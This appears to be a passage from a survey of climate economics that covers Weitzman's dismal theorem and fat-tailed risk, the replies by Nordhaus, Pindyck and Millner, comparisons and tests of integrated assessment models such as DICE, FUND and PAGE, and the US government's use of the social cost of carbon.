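To describe the uncertainty about c, let y be its natural logarithm, so that y = 0 means no change from today, y = −2.3 a fall to 10 percent of today's level and y = −4.6 a fall to 1 percent. If y has a normal distribution and the analyst knows its spread, s, expected marginal utility is finite. Thousands of economic studies rely on this result.

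But nobody knows s, which Weitzman loosely compares to climate sensitivity. The analyst starts with a prior belief that weights each value of s in proportion to s^(−k), then updates it using n observations. To make a prediction, the analyst has to average over all the values of s that remain possible, and the largest ones account for most of the probability of extreme outcomes. If there is a 1 percent chance that the true spread is three times the assumed one, the chance of an outcome five assumed standard deviations below the average rises from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 2,100.

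Averaging over every value of s in this way gives a distribution with a polynomial tail, meaning that far from the center the probability density shrinks only as |y|^(−(n + k)). The value of an extra dollar grows exponentially, as e^(φ|y|), and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. Suppose φ is 2 and n + k is 10. Going from y = −10 to y = −20 cuts the density about a thousandfold but makes an extra dollar 485 million times as valuable. Each worse range of outcomes therefore adds more to the total than the last, and expected marginal utility is infinite. More evidence increases n, but expected marginal utility remains infinite for any finite n.

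In practice, the amount of evidence matters a great deal, because the exponential begins to dominate only when |y| exceeds (n + k)/φ. With n + k at 10, this happens once consumption has fallen below 0.7 percent of today's level. With n + k at 100, the whole world's consumption would have to fall to a tiny fraction of a cent, and an infinity that arises only there is no guide to climate policy.

Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption, below which society does not survive. He derived it from the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If V is that value divided by yearly consumption per person, the minimum is

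D = [1 + (φ − 1) × V]^(−1/(φ − 1))

Estimates of V for individuals are roughly 100, which gives a minimum of about 1 percent of today's consumption when φ is 2. V should presumably be higher for the survival of civilization, and a value of 1,000 lowers the minimum to 0.1 percent. With a minimum in place, expected marginal utility is finite, but the theorem formally states that it grows without limit as V rises.

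Weitzman's example is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If V is 1,000, people should be willing to give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. If V is 100, the same equations give 33 percent, and nobody has a good way of choosing between the two values.

### Where to cut the tail

A simpler tail leads to the same difficulty. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is 0.01c, so there is a 1 percent chance of any fall at all and a 0.1 percent chance of losing more than nine tenths. Risk aversion is again 2. If the modeler ignores all outcomes below some cutoff d, the tail contributes

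0.01 × (1/d − 1)

to expected marginal utility:

| Lowest consumption the modeler considers | Chance of a worse outcome | Contribution of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of today's | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.99 |
| 0.01% | 1 in a million | 100 |

If the future is otherwise as rich as the present, expected marginal utility without the tail is about 1. The tail adds little to this if it is cut off at 10 percent, but makes up almost the entire total if it is cut off at 0.01 percent. Of the 100 in the last row, 99 comes from outcomes with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. An ordinary Monte Carlo run with a thousand draws would probably include none of them. Every contribution roughly doubles if the modeler counts outcomes below the cutoff as consumption at the cutoff instead of dropping them.

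This tail is thinner than the one in the theorem. The sum grows without limit here only because risk aversion (2) is larger than the exponent on c (1). If the chance of falling below c were 0.01c³, the tail would contribute at most 0.03, wherever the modeler cut it off. In the theorem, the probability falls more slowly than any power of c as c approaches zero, so any risk aversion above zero is enough to make the sum grow without limit.

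### Nordhaus on the special conditions

Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but thought the theorem held only under special conditions. The value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and low consumption has to remain likely enough for this to matter.

Nordhaus illustrated the first condition with a hypothetical asteroid that might destroy the Earth but that society could deflect for $10 trillion. With this type of utility function and risk aversion above 1, society would pay the $10 trillion even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so he concluded that the function is wrong when consumption is near zero.

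Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same utility function in all his models and was "making my case for me." If a standard assumption gives absurd answers for extreme outcomes, modelers need a different one, and their results will depend on which they choose. This is a good answer to anyone who trusts DICE's results for a catastrophe, but in giving it Weitzman concedes that the infinity comes from the utility function and not from the climate.

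Nordhaus also noted that the theorem doesn't include a policy. A tail risk matters to a decision only to the extent that the decision changes the risk. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, for example, they would make the expected loss enormous without affecting what society should do.

Nordhaus tested the second condition by looking for an upper limit on climate sensitivity. He used an Antarctic ice core that records carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation between the two exaggerates how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet and can serve as an upper bound. This bound was about 11 °C, and he suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12 °C.

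Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, gives another physical reason to doubt extreme warming within any particular period. The climate's adjustment time grows with the square of its sensitivity, so a climate with a sensitivity of 12 °C takes about 16 times as long to adjust as one with a sensitivity of 3 °C. In a simple model with this property, warming at any given date has an upper limit, however high the sensitivity.

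But Millner points out that even if temperature has a limit, consumption could reach zero at some finite temperature. If there is any chance of that, and risk aversion is at least 1, expected welfare is infinitely bad even without a fat tail. The damage function in DICE-2023 reaches a 100 percent loss at 17 °C. At Nordhaus's limit of 12 °C it gives a loss of 50 percent, so the model avoids the problem. The squared form of the Howard and Sterner variant does not avoid it, because it reaches a 100 percent loss at 10 °C, below that limit. Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using their equation at such temperatures, but a modeler who wants to include the tail has to use some equation there.

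Nordhaus also studied past economic disasters, using data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to examine declines over ten-year periods. Output fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of cases, mostly because of wars and turmoil in commodity prices. The chance of output falling below a fraction c of its starting level was roughly proportional to c^4.2, and he judged this tail too thin to cause trouble at normal levels of risk aversion.

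The evidence is weaker for the worst cases. For declines of more than 70 percent, the exponent was only about 2.4. By the rule in the worked example, a risk aversion of 3, which is within the usual range of estimates, would then be enough to make the sum infinite. (Nordhaus's threshold is one point higher because he applies the exponent to the probability density, although his estimates describe the cumulative chance.) All the most extreme observations come from one country, Liberia, so the data can't settle the question. People in a collapsing country can also trade with other countries, receive aid from them or move there, which would not be possible if the whole world were in trouble.

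### An infinite price for the first dollar

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that the best total amount to spend on the future can be finite even when the first dollar spent is infinitely valuable. An infinite expected marginal utility is therefore not a reason to spend everything on the future.

The worked example shows how. Suppose people in the future will be as rich as people today, apart from the 1 percent chance of a fall, and that people today can store consumption for them without loss. Ignoring time preference, the best share of today's consumption to store, a, satisfies

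(1 − a)^(−2) = 0.99 × (1 + a)^(−2) + 0.01 × [1/a − 1/(1 + a)]

The left side is what people today lose by storing the last unit, and the right side is its expected value to people in the future. The solution is about 0.048, so society should store 4.8 percent of its consumption. The first unit is infinitely valuable because it might go to people who have almost nothing. Once the store holds 4.8 percent, nobody in the future can have less than that, which removes the dangerous part of the tail.

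If such a store exists, this defeats the claim that society should spend everything. Millner doubts that abatement works this way. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. Abatement makes bad outcomes less likely, but money spent on wind farms does not guarantee anyone a minimum income if the climate collapses anyway.

Millner therefore changed the model so that spending affects only the probabilities. He assumed that consumption shrinks with the square of temperature when warming is extreme, as in the 2008 version of DICE, and that temperature has the fat tail from Roe and Baker's formula. If policy can't make that tail thinner, expected welfare is finite only when φ is below 1.5. With a steeper damage function based on Weitzman's, the limit falls to 1.15. But the calculation uses eventual warming, which at high sensitivities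 would take so long to arrive that discounting could remove most of the effect. It shows that Horowitz and Lange's answer depends on what abatement can guarantee, but it doesn't restore the case for unlimited spending.

### Pindyck on thin tails

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, thought economists were paying too much attention to whether the tail is fat. He compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century, a thin-tailed exponential and a fat-tailed Pareto. Both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5 °C, but the chance of at least 10 °C is 0.7 percent in the exponential and 4.1 percent in the Pareto.

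Pindyck set risk aversion at 2 and assumed that consumption equals 1/(1 + T), where T is the warming in degrees. Expected marginal utility is then 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one. But he saw no reason for the value of an extra dollar to rise forever. Even if a catastrophe kills everyone, its cost might be a large multiple of the value of a statistical life, which is still finite. He therefore assumed that the value of a dollar stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give the following expected marginal utilities:

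| Warming at which the value of a dollar stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15 °C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the value of a dollar stops rising with warming at any point below about 10 °C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on abatement than the fat-tailed one. Catastrophe is less likely under the thin-tailed distribution, but moderate warming is more likely, with a 36 percent chance of at least 2 °C compared with 23 percent under the fat-tailed one.

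The result depends heavily on Pindyck's damage equation, which halves consumption at 1 °C of warming and cuts it by two thirds at 2 °C. The world has already passed 1 °C without losing half its income. If damage stayed small up to 4.5 °C and rose steeply after that, the fat-tailed distribution would give the larger answer almost wherever the limit was. But Pindyck is still right that the case for insurance against catastrophe depends on the whole distribution and on how bad each outcome would be, and a fat tail alone doesn't determine either.

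He also argued that climate change competes with other possible catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism or a pandemic. If there were twelve, and society would pay 10 percent of its output to avoid any one of them alone, paying that much for all twelve would take 120 percent of output, so it would have to pay less for each.

Weitzman had a partial answer. He listed asteroids, nanotechnology and runaway computer systems among the possible disasters, but thought climate change more worrying. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past impacts to estimate the danger from large asteroids. He put the chance of 20 °C of warming at 1 percent, roughly 10,000 times the chance of a once-in-a-hundred-million-years impact over the same two centuries. This comparison relies on the least certain number in his paper. It also doesn't remove the budget problem, since the same money would still have to cover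 any second danger of similar size.

In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2012), Pindyck fitted probability distributions to published studies of warming and its economic effects. He found that society would generally give up less than 2 percent of its consumption to limit warming, even to a low level, unless he assumed extreme values or a large shift in the temperature distribution. He considered this consistent with moderate abatement. But he drew these distributions from the same few studies whose treatment of extremes was in dispute, so his result can't show that the true tail is harmless.

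### Choosing a utility function

Millner divides the objections into three groups. Some critics question whether the theorem is relevant to policy, others whether the tail is fat, and others whether the utility function is suitable. He thinks modest changes to the model can answer the first two groups of objections, but he accepts the third.

One remedy is to add a constant, b, to consumption, so that an extra dollar is worth (c + b)^(−φ). A small constant makes little difference at ordinary levels of consumption, and it keeps the value of a dollar finite, though large, at zero consumption. In the worked example, the whole tail, with no cutoff, contributes 0.09 if b is 0.1 and 100 if b is 0.0001. Cutting the tail at 10 percent and at 0.01 percent produced the same figures, so the modeler has replaced one uncertain choice with another.

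Millner is more optimistic. In a test with a very fat tail and φ at 4, expected marginal utility fell by a factor of about 100 million as a constant of this kind rose from 0.001 to 1, but it changed little above 1. He suggests that a constant above 1 might be reasonable. He also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky, which implies that if utility is bounded, events below some probability can't change which of two policies is better. But that probability depends on the policies and the bound, so if the worst outcome is bad enough, a one-in-a-million chance may still be too large to ignore.

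No experiment can determine the constant for society. People reveal something about their own attitude to risk when they buy insurance or accept dangerous jobs, but Millner shows that these preferences may be hard to combine. In his example, everyone's utility has a finite lower limit, but a few people are extremely averse to risk. When a planner adds up everyone's utility, total welfare can still be infinitely bad, because the most risk-averse people dominate the sum. A survey would probably miss these people, and it is debatable whether a policy for everyone should depend on them so heavily.

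Another problem is that Weitzman's model treats catastrophe as very low consumption and has no equation for population. Nobody could live on 0.01 percent of today's average income, so a catastrophe on that scale would mean mass death. The model's measure of each future is the average welfare of the people in it. Millner prefers to add up welfare across people, counting each life only by the amount its welfare exceeds a fixed level. This gives catastrophes less weight, because fewer people are alive to experience the worst conditions. The modeler then has to choose that level and decide how much is lost when people who might have lived are never born.

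### Weitzman's later versions

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman called infinity "a side show." His main concern was that reasonable assumptions about extremes lead to very different answers. He compared two distributions for climate sensitivity, one fat-tailed and one thin-tailed, that agree at 3 °C and 4.5 °C. The chance of exceeding 10 °C is 1.4 percent in the first and less than one in a million in the second, and scientists have little evidence for choosing between them.

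He also conceded that a fat tail for temperature is not enough by itself. In the version of DICE he examined, 10 °C of warming reduces output by 19 percent. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for two centuries, that loss leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. With damage that mild, even a substantial chance of extreme warming hardly affects policy.

Weitzman then tried to put a price on avoiding 10 °C of warming. An American's statistical life is worth about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If greenhouse gases reached 800 parts per million, his fat-tailed distribution would give about a 1 in 20 chance of at least 10 °C. If warming that large meant the death of humanity, each person should be willing to pay ten years' income, a twentieth of 200, to avoid the risk. Weitzman listed reasons this figure might be far too high or far too low, and he offered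 it to illustrate how hard it is to set an upper limit.

In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), Weitzman reduced the theorem to two possible futures, one normal and one catastrophic. If the probability of the catastrophe falls slowly enough as its severity increases, the social cost of carbon goes to infinity. He called this "an absurd result" and said something must be wrong with the model. He admitted he had no good answer to why the probability should fall so slowly, but he kept the theorem as a warning to check extreme outcomes before trusting a cost-benefit result.

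This version also weakens the effect of the tail, because abatement raises future consumption by a percentage and so does little for people who have almost nothing. In the worked example, moving the cutoff from 10 percent to 0.01 percent raises the tail's contribution to the value of abatement from 0.02 to only 0.09, compared with a rise from 0.09 to 100 in the original version. The sum still has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that the cutoff hardly matters. With a risk aversion of 3, the figures match those in the original version.

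An experiment by Simon Dietz indicates how large the effect can be in a full model. Dietz ran PAGE with fat-tailed risks in 2011 and did not allow losses to exceed 99 percent of consumption. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, reproduces the results, in 2008 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide:

| Emissions path | Time preference | Elasticity | Average cost | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
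|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 0.1% | 1 | $445 | $21 to $1,862 |
| Business as usual | 1.5% | 3 | $346 | $5 to $1,359 |
| Stabilization at 550 parts per million | 0.1% | 1 | $378 | $27 to $1,741 |
| Stabilization at 550 parts per million | 1.5% | 3 | $224 | $4 to $335 |

These averages are several times the $43 that a US government working group obtained from PAGE at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, although the two studies differ in more than their tails. Discounting still matters, contrary to the strongest reading of Weitzman's theorem, but it matters less than usual. Without the tail, moving from the first pair of values to the second would normally cut the social cost of carbon drastically, as it did in the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, but here it lowers the average by only 22 percent on the business-as-usual path. The higher elasticity makes the model discount future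 damages more heavily when people grow richer, but it also gives much more weight to the few runs in which they end up poor. In the last row, the average is two thirds as large as the 95th percentile, so a small share of very bad runs probably accounts for much of the average.

Changing the 99 percent limit could move these averages again, especially where the elasticity is 3. A modeler who runs DICE with climate sensitivity fixed at 3 °C is also choosing how to treat the extremes, because this gives every higher value a probability of zero.

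## Testing the model: uncertainty runs, model comparisons and past projections

Modelers can get other inputs wrong besides climate sensitivity. Nobody can measure the social cost of carbon (SCC), the models' main result, so economists have tested the models less directly. They have varied the inputs at random, compared models with one another, tested the growth equations on past data, and checked how much Nordhaus's projections have changed since 1992.

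### What can be measured

Even perfect records in the year 2300 wouldn't show the SCC of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The SCC is the difference in damage between a future with the extra ton and one without, and only one of those futures will happen. In the earlier hand calculation, the extra ton warms the world by less than a trillionth of a degree, which no instrument could detect. The harm also extends over centuries, and adding it up requires a discount rate, which is partly a value judgment.

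Governments and scientists measure many of the quantities behind the SCC every year, including population, output, interest rates, emissions, carbon dioxide concentrations and global temperature. The prices of solar panels and emission permits show part of the cost of abatement. Damage is harder to check. Millner and McDermott (2016), in *Model confirmation in climate economics*, point out that the results depend heavily on how fast damage rises at high temperatures, and the world has warmed too little so far to test that.

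Even a measurable projection can be hard to test, because the baseline assumes that current policies continue. If governments tighten those policies, emissions in 2050 will fall below the baseline, but that won't show the baseline was wrong.

### Six models and a million draws

Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, ran the same Monte Carlo experiment on six models. The simplest, DICE, treats the world as a single region. The most complex, IGSM, joins an economic model of many industries to a full model of the earth system. An earlier comparison by a US government working group covered three models, but climate sensitivity was the only uncertain input it standardized across them.

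The researchers varied three inputs. For growth in output per person, they surveyed experts and used the 13 complete answers, which gave a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year. For population growth, they took a standard deviation of 0.22 points from a research institute in Austria. For climate sensitivity, they used a distribution from a 2012 study that combined several kinds of evidence.

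Running the largest models a million times would take too long, so each team ran its model 125 times, once for every combination of five values of each input. The researchers then fitted a simple equation with linear, squared and cross terms to each model's results, and used the equation instead of the model for the million random draws. The equations explained more than 99.5 percent of the variation in temperature. To check the method, the researchers also ran the full FUND model a million times. The equation's averages were within 0.3 percent of the full model's and its standard deviations within 1.2 percent, except for damage, where the errors were 7 and 44 percent. The 125 runs reached only the 83rd percentile of economic growth, so results for faster growth are extrapolations.

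Averaged over the six models, median warming in 2100 was 3.8 °C, with 90 percent of draws between 2.5 and 5.5 °C. World output varied much more, with 90 percent of draws between $115 trillion and $1,946 trillion, because small differences in growth compound. One extra standard deviation of growth, kept up for 90 years, makes people about 2.7 times as rich.

To find out which input mattered most, the researchers widened each distribution by half. Widening the distribution for economic growth increased the spread of damage by about 80 percent and the spread of temperature by 29 percent. For climate sensitivity, the increases were about 5 and 19 percent respectively, and for population they were smaller still.

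They also compared the spread caused by the inputs with the differences between models. The six models' average projections for 2100 had a standard deviation of 0.26 °C, compared with 0.95 °C for all the draws together. Anyone who judged the uncertainty from the disagreement between models, as the IPCC and others often do, would understate it by a factor of almost four. For the SCC, however, the differences between models were 80 percent as large as the total spread. (These are ratios of standard deviations. As shares of the variance, a more common measure, model differences account for about 7 percent of the uncertainty in temperature and 64 percent of that in the SCC.)

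Only three of the models include climate damage. Their results for the SCC, in 2005 dollars, are:

| | Median warming in 2100 | Median SCC for 2020 | 5th to 95th percentile of the SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 3.75 °C | $18 | $5 to $51 |
| WITCH | 3.72 °C | $15 | $9 to $24 |
| FUND | 3.63 °C | $2 | $0.40 to $7 |

The three models project nearly the same warming, but DICE's median SCC is almost nine times FUND's, mainly because FUND has a much milder damage function. The SCC is low in all three models partly because the discount rates in these runs average about 4.5 percent until 2050.

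Gillingham and colleagues conclude that uncertain inputs matter more than differences between models, which is true of temperature and output but not of the SCC, the number regulators use. The SCC result also depends on what counts as an input. The researchers didn't vary damage because half the models don't include it, so every disagreement about damage appears as a difference between models. If they had also drawn the damage coefficient at random, much of the 80 percent attributed to differences between models would probably have counted as input uncertainty instead.

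The models' agreement about warming is also weaker evidence than it looks. Modelers have compared their baselines for years and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have adjusted them to match. The models differ more away from the baseline. An extra degree of climate sensitivity adds about 0.4 °C to warming in 2100 in the least responsive model and nearly 1 °C in the most responsive.

### Can probabilities make up for missing knowledge?

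In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck argues that integrated assessment models create "a perception of knowledge and precision that is illusory." Some of their defenders had proposed assigning probability distributions to the uncertain parameters and using Monte Carlo runs. He replied that this "would buy us nothing," because economists who know little or nothing about a relationship have no good basis for choosing its distribution.

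Gillingham and colleagues give the best answer in defending their own method. They concede that nobody can derive these probabilities from observed frequencies, so they rely on subjective probability. This approach goes back to Frank Ramsey, who also gave the discounting rule its name. On this view, a probability expresses the odds an informed scientist would accept in a bet. Experts who give even odds that population growth will fall between 0.5 and 2 percent a year should be equally willing to bet for or against it.

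This is a good defense of the study's three inputs, because the researchers could check the probabilities against other evidence. They compared the spread for population growth with the errors in past projections and with the record of the last thousand years, and the spread for economic growth with a statistical forecast from historical data. Both matched fairly well, although newer United Nations projections imply less than half as much uncertainty about population.

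Nobody can make such a check for damage at 6 °C. Suppose a modeler gives equal odds to the DICE-2023 curve, which puts the loss at 12.5 percent, and Weitzman's, which puts it at 50 percent. The expected loss is then 31 percent. With nine-to-one odds in favor of DICE, it is 16 percent, and no observation favors one set of odds over the other. Pindyck is right about this case, but "nothing" is too harsh a verdict on the whole method. The six-model study showed that most of the uncertainty about future damage in these models comes from long-run economic growth, which economists have studied less carefully than population or climate sensitivity.

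### Planning without knowing the future

In a Monte Carlo run of DICE, the planner still has perfect foresight, and only the modeler is uncertain. In a stochastic model, a single planner must act before knowing how things will turn out and can change course later. In some of these models the planner also learns, for example by starting with a rough estimate of climate sensitivity, improving it as evidence arrives, and tightening or loosening policy accordingly.

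Cai distinguishes an uncertain parameter, which has a fixed but unknown value, from a risk, which is a random event with a known probability. Learning can reduce uncertainty about a parameter, but the planner can only prepare for a risk.

With Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek, Cai built DSICE, a stochastic version of DICE with both economic and climate risks. Random shocks push productivity up or down, sometimes for long periods. The climate can also pass a tipping point, with a probability in each period of

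p = 1 − exp[−h × (T − T₀)]

when the temperature T is above a threshold T₀, and zero otherwise. If h were 0.01, a world 2 °C above the threshold would have about a 2 percent chance of tipping in each period. How long the change takes and how much damage it finally does are random too.

In this model, the SCC before the tipping point is well above the figure in DICE, because cutting emissions might prevent or delay crossing it. The SCC drops as soon as the tipping point is crossed, even though most of the damage is still to come, because abatement can no longer prevent the crossing. But if several tipping points are linked, crossing one can raise the SCC by making the others more likely.

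Economic shocks or a tipping point can each raise the SCC above its level in DICE, but in Cai's examples the two together raise it no further. Greater risk aversion can even lower the SCC when growth is the only risk, provided people are fairly willing to shift consumption from one year to another. DICE can't reproduce this result because it uses a single number, the consumption elasticity, for both risk aversion and willingness to shift consumption, while DSICE uses a separate number for each.

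Modelers using DSICE still have to decide how to treat extreme outcomes. Cai and his co-authors replaced the normal distributions of the economic shocks with bounded ones so that the averages would be finite. Stochastic modeling also takes so much computing that researchers often can't apply it to large IAMs.

### The physics of DICE, FUND and PAGE

When two models give different answers, it is often hard to tell whether the difference comes from the physics or the economics. Calel and Stainforth (2017), in *On the physics of three integrated assessment models*, separated the two by testing only the temperature equations. They fed the same radiative forcing into FUND, PAGE and two older versions of DICE, as if all four had the same economy and carbon cycle.

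They first had to translate the models into common terms. FUND and PAGE both reduce to

C × (yearly change in T) = F − k × T

where F is the forcing, C is the energy needed to warm the surface by one degree, and k measures how much more heat the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. Temperature stops rising when the two terms on the right are equal. A larger C slows the warming but doesn't change where it ends. DICE has a second equation, for the deep ocean.

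Under the highest of four standard emissions scenarios, the warmest and coolest projections differed by 0.39 °C in 2100 and by 1.61 °C in 2300. Under the second highest, the date when warming reaches the 3 to 4 °C associated with dieback of the Amazon rainforest differed by 20 to 117 years.

How much these gaps matter depends on the damage function and the discount rate. In the highest scenario, with Nordhaus's damage function and a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of damage averages $54 trillion and the models differ by $6 trillion, or 0.2 percent of the value of future output. At a discount rate of 2 percent the difference is 6.6 percent of future output, and with Weitzman's damage function it is 29 percent.

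Calel and Stainforth then gave the models the same physical parameter values. FUND and PAGE became almost identical. With three of the four sets of values, all the models were within 0.3 °C of each other in 2100, though the gap could reach nearly 1 °C by 2300. Calel and Stainforth attribute most of the original disagreement to the parameter values and the rest to the form of the equations.

The values the models share may be a bigger problem than the ones they disagree about, because comparing the models only with one another can't reveal an error they all make. Warming the surface by one degree takes between 1.42 and 1.73 billion joules per square meter in these models, while the scientific estimate that Calel and Stainforth use for comparison is centered on 0.8 billion. All the models therefore probably warm too slowly. Dietz and colleagues later found the same fault by a different method,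 and Barrage and Nordhaus corrected it in DICE.

FUND's response time, a measure of how long warming takes to arrive, rises from 44 years at a climate sensitivity of 3 °C to about 132 years at 6 °C. It would only double in the equation above with C fixed. The extra delay postpones the worst warming until its damages are discounted to almost nothing. It probably also helps explain why FUND's projections responded so little to climate sensitivity in the six-model study.

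Some errors come from a model's numerical methods rather than its physics or economics. Cai, Judd and Lontzek found that the ten-year time steps in older versions of DICE raised the optimal carbon tax by up to about 50 percent compared with one-year steps.

### DICE's growth equations on American history

The economic half of DICE has had far fewer tests of this kind. Millner and McDermott tested its growth equations because the model's results depend so heavily on them. With a time preference of 1 percent and an elasticity of 2, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $5 today if consumption grows by 1 percent a year, and about $0.70 if it grows by 2 percent.

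Millner and McDermott estimated the starting rate of productivity growth and the speed of its decline from American data for 1870 to 1920, then projected the economy forward as someone in 1920 could have done. They made the test easier by supplying the true size of the future labor force. The equations fitted the first fifty years well and the projection looked reasonable, but it fell far short of actual output in the second half of the twentieth century. Nothing in the data before 1920 pointed to the surge in productivity after the Second World War.

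A poor result from one starting date could be chance, so they repeated the test for every year from 1900 to 1980, using the previous 30 years to predict the next 30. In most cases, actual growth fell outside the projected range. Fifty-year projections did well after the war but poorly before it. Errors over 30 years matter even though climate change is slow, because under common settings about half of the SCC in DICE comes from that period.

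The test covers one country, and world growth may be steadier. The projected ranges were narrow because they allowed for uncertainty in the two estimated numbers but not for wars or depressions. The experts' answers in the six-model study imply a range of more than 2 percentage points either side of the middle. A range that wide would probably have included many of the outcomes that the test's ranges missed. The results are therefore strong evidence against using a single growth path, but weaker evidence against using a wide distribution of paths.

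A more elaborate theory may not help. Millner and McDermott also tried two models that other economists had proposed as replacements for the equation in DICE. In both models, investment drives productivity. In each case, they either couldn't estimate the model from historical data or found that its projections became wildly unstable. They compare growth theory to natural selection, which explains why species differ but doesn't predict how they will evolve.

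DICE calculates economic growth itself, so researchers can compare its past growth projections with what happened. FUND and PAGE take growth from outside scenarios, which nobody can check until the years they cover have passed. A Monte Carlo run can't replace this comparison, because it takes the model's equations as given.

### Three decades of revisions

In his review of DICE from 1992 to 2017, Nordhaus compared the change in each projection with the model's estimated uncertainty about it, measured as the standard deviation in Monte Carlo runs. According to the PCHES summary, the changes in the projections for 2100, in standard deviations, were 1.03 for output, 1.02 for damage as a share of output, 0.79 for the carbon dioxide concentration, −0.15 for industrial emissions and 1.22 for temperature.

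Temperature has the highest ratio because its estimated uncertainty was much smaller, although the economic projections changed far more in absolute terms. None of these ratios looks alarming, but the test is lenient. Nordhaus estimated the uncertainty with later versions of the model, after much of the change had happened. The revisions so far are also only part of the eventual error, since most of the century is still to come. Projections that have already moved by a full standard deviation suggest that the estimated uncertainty was, if anything, too small.

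Barrage and Nordhaus extended the comparison in their April 2023 working paper. Output is in trillions of 2019 dollars:

| | 1992 version | 2016 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial emissions in 2015, billion tons | 42.3 | 35.7 | 36.5 |
| Carbon dioxide in 2015, parts per million | 399 | 400 | 402 |
| Warming in 2015 | 1.17 °C | 1.16 °C | 1.15 °C |
| World output in 2015 | 41.9 | 113.4 | 118.3 |
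| Industrial emissions in 2100, billion tons | 78.7 | 70.8 | 91.6 |
| Carbon dioxide in 2100, parts per million | 670 | 854 | 884 |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.28 °C | 4.49 °C | 3.97 °C |
| World output in 2100 | 109.3 | 816.3 | 774.1 |

The 1992 version's projections of atmospheric carbon dioxide and temperature for 2015 were almost exactly right. These were easier to project than emissions, because carbon dioxide accumulates slowly and most of the 2015 total was already in the air in 1992. The projection for emissions was about 16 percent too high.

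Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of output projections "a complete disaster." The projection for 2100 is now seven times the one made in 1992. Part of the increase comes from a change of units. The 1992 version converted other countries' output into dollars at market exchange rates, while later versions use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries and so makes their economies look larger.

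Comparing growth within each version removes most of this effect. Between 2015 and 2100, output grows 2.6-fold in the 1992 version and 6.5-fold in the 2023 version, or about 1.1 and 2.2 percent a year. Most of the large gap between the projections is therefore real. Barrage and Nordhaus attribute it to the pessimism about growth that was common in the 1980s. They also lowered the 2016 figure slightly because of the pandemic, deglobalization and international conflict.

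Emissions changed much less than output because Nordhaus also revised carbon intensity, in the opposite direction. For 2015, the 1992 version has about 1 ton of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output, and the 2023 version has about 0.3. Part of the difference again comes from the change of units, but the revisions show that a model can project emissions fairly well when both underlying numbers are far off. The errors don't cancel in the rest of the model, because output also determines how much there is for climate change to damage and how rich future people will be.

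The 1992 version did not report an SCC. Barrage and Nordhaus reran its baseline and obtained $18 a ton, compared with $61 in the 2023 version, both in 2019 dollars. They attribute the increase to changes in damage estimates, discount rates and projected output, but have not yet worked out how much each contributed.

The increase can show whether earlier uncertainty ranges were wide enough, but not how wrong the old figure was, since there is no true value to compare it with. In 2005 dollars, $61 is about $47, which lies between the 90th and 95th percentiles of the distribution for DICE in the six-model study, published five years earlier. Two rounds of revisions moved the model's central estimate close to the top of its earlier range, partly because the study had held the damage function and time preference fixed, and Barrage and Nordhaus changed both.

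## Putting the result to use in government

Over three decades of revisions, the baseline social cost of carbon (SCC) in DICE rose from $18 to $61 a ton. The US government's figure has moved much further in less time, with federal agencies using values from $1 to $190 for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. In 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a price on climate harm wherever the law allows. New research explains some of these changes, but others came from decisions about whose losses to count and how heavily to discount them.

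Agencies need an SCC figure because a 1993 executive order requires them to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. As far as the law permits, they may adopt only rules whose benefits justify their costs. Suppose a standard for commercial refrigerators would prevent a million tons of emissions in 2030. The agency multiplies a million by the SCC for 2030 and discounts the result to the present. It does the same for other years and adds the total to the rule's other benefits, such as lower electricity bills. The method assumes that the rule is too small to change the harm done by each remaining ton, which is true of almost any single regulation.

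### The court ruling against zero

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel-economy standards for pickups, SUVs and other light trucks. For the 2011 model year, it tightened the standard until the last improvement cost as much as it was worth. The agency counted fuel savings and the noise and crashes caused by extra driving, but it gave no value to cutting carbon dioxide, saying that published estimates varied too widely.

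States and environmental groups sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against the agency in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). The judges accepted that there was a range of estimates but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero." Several groups had proposed $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide, the figure a National Academy of Sciences committee had used. NHTSA's lawyer conceded that the range began above zero but argued that the agency had placed no value on carbon rather than a value of zero, and the judges saw no difference between the two.

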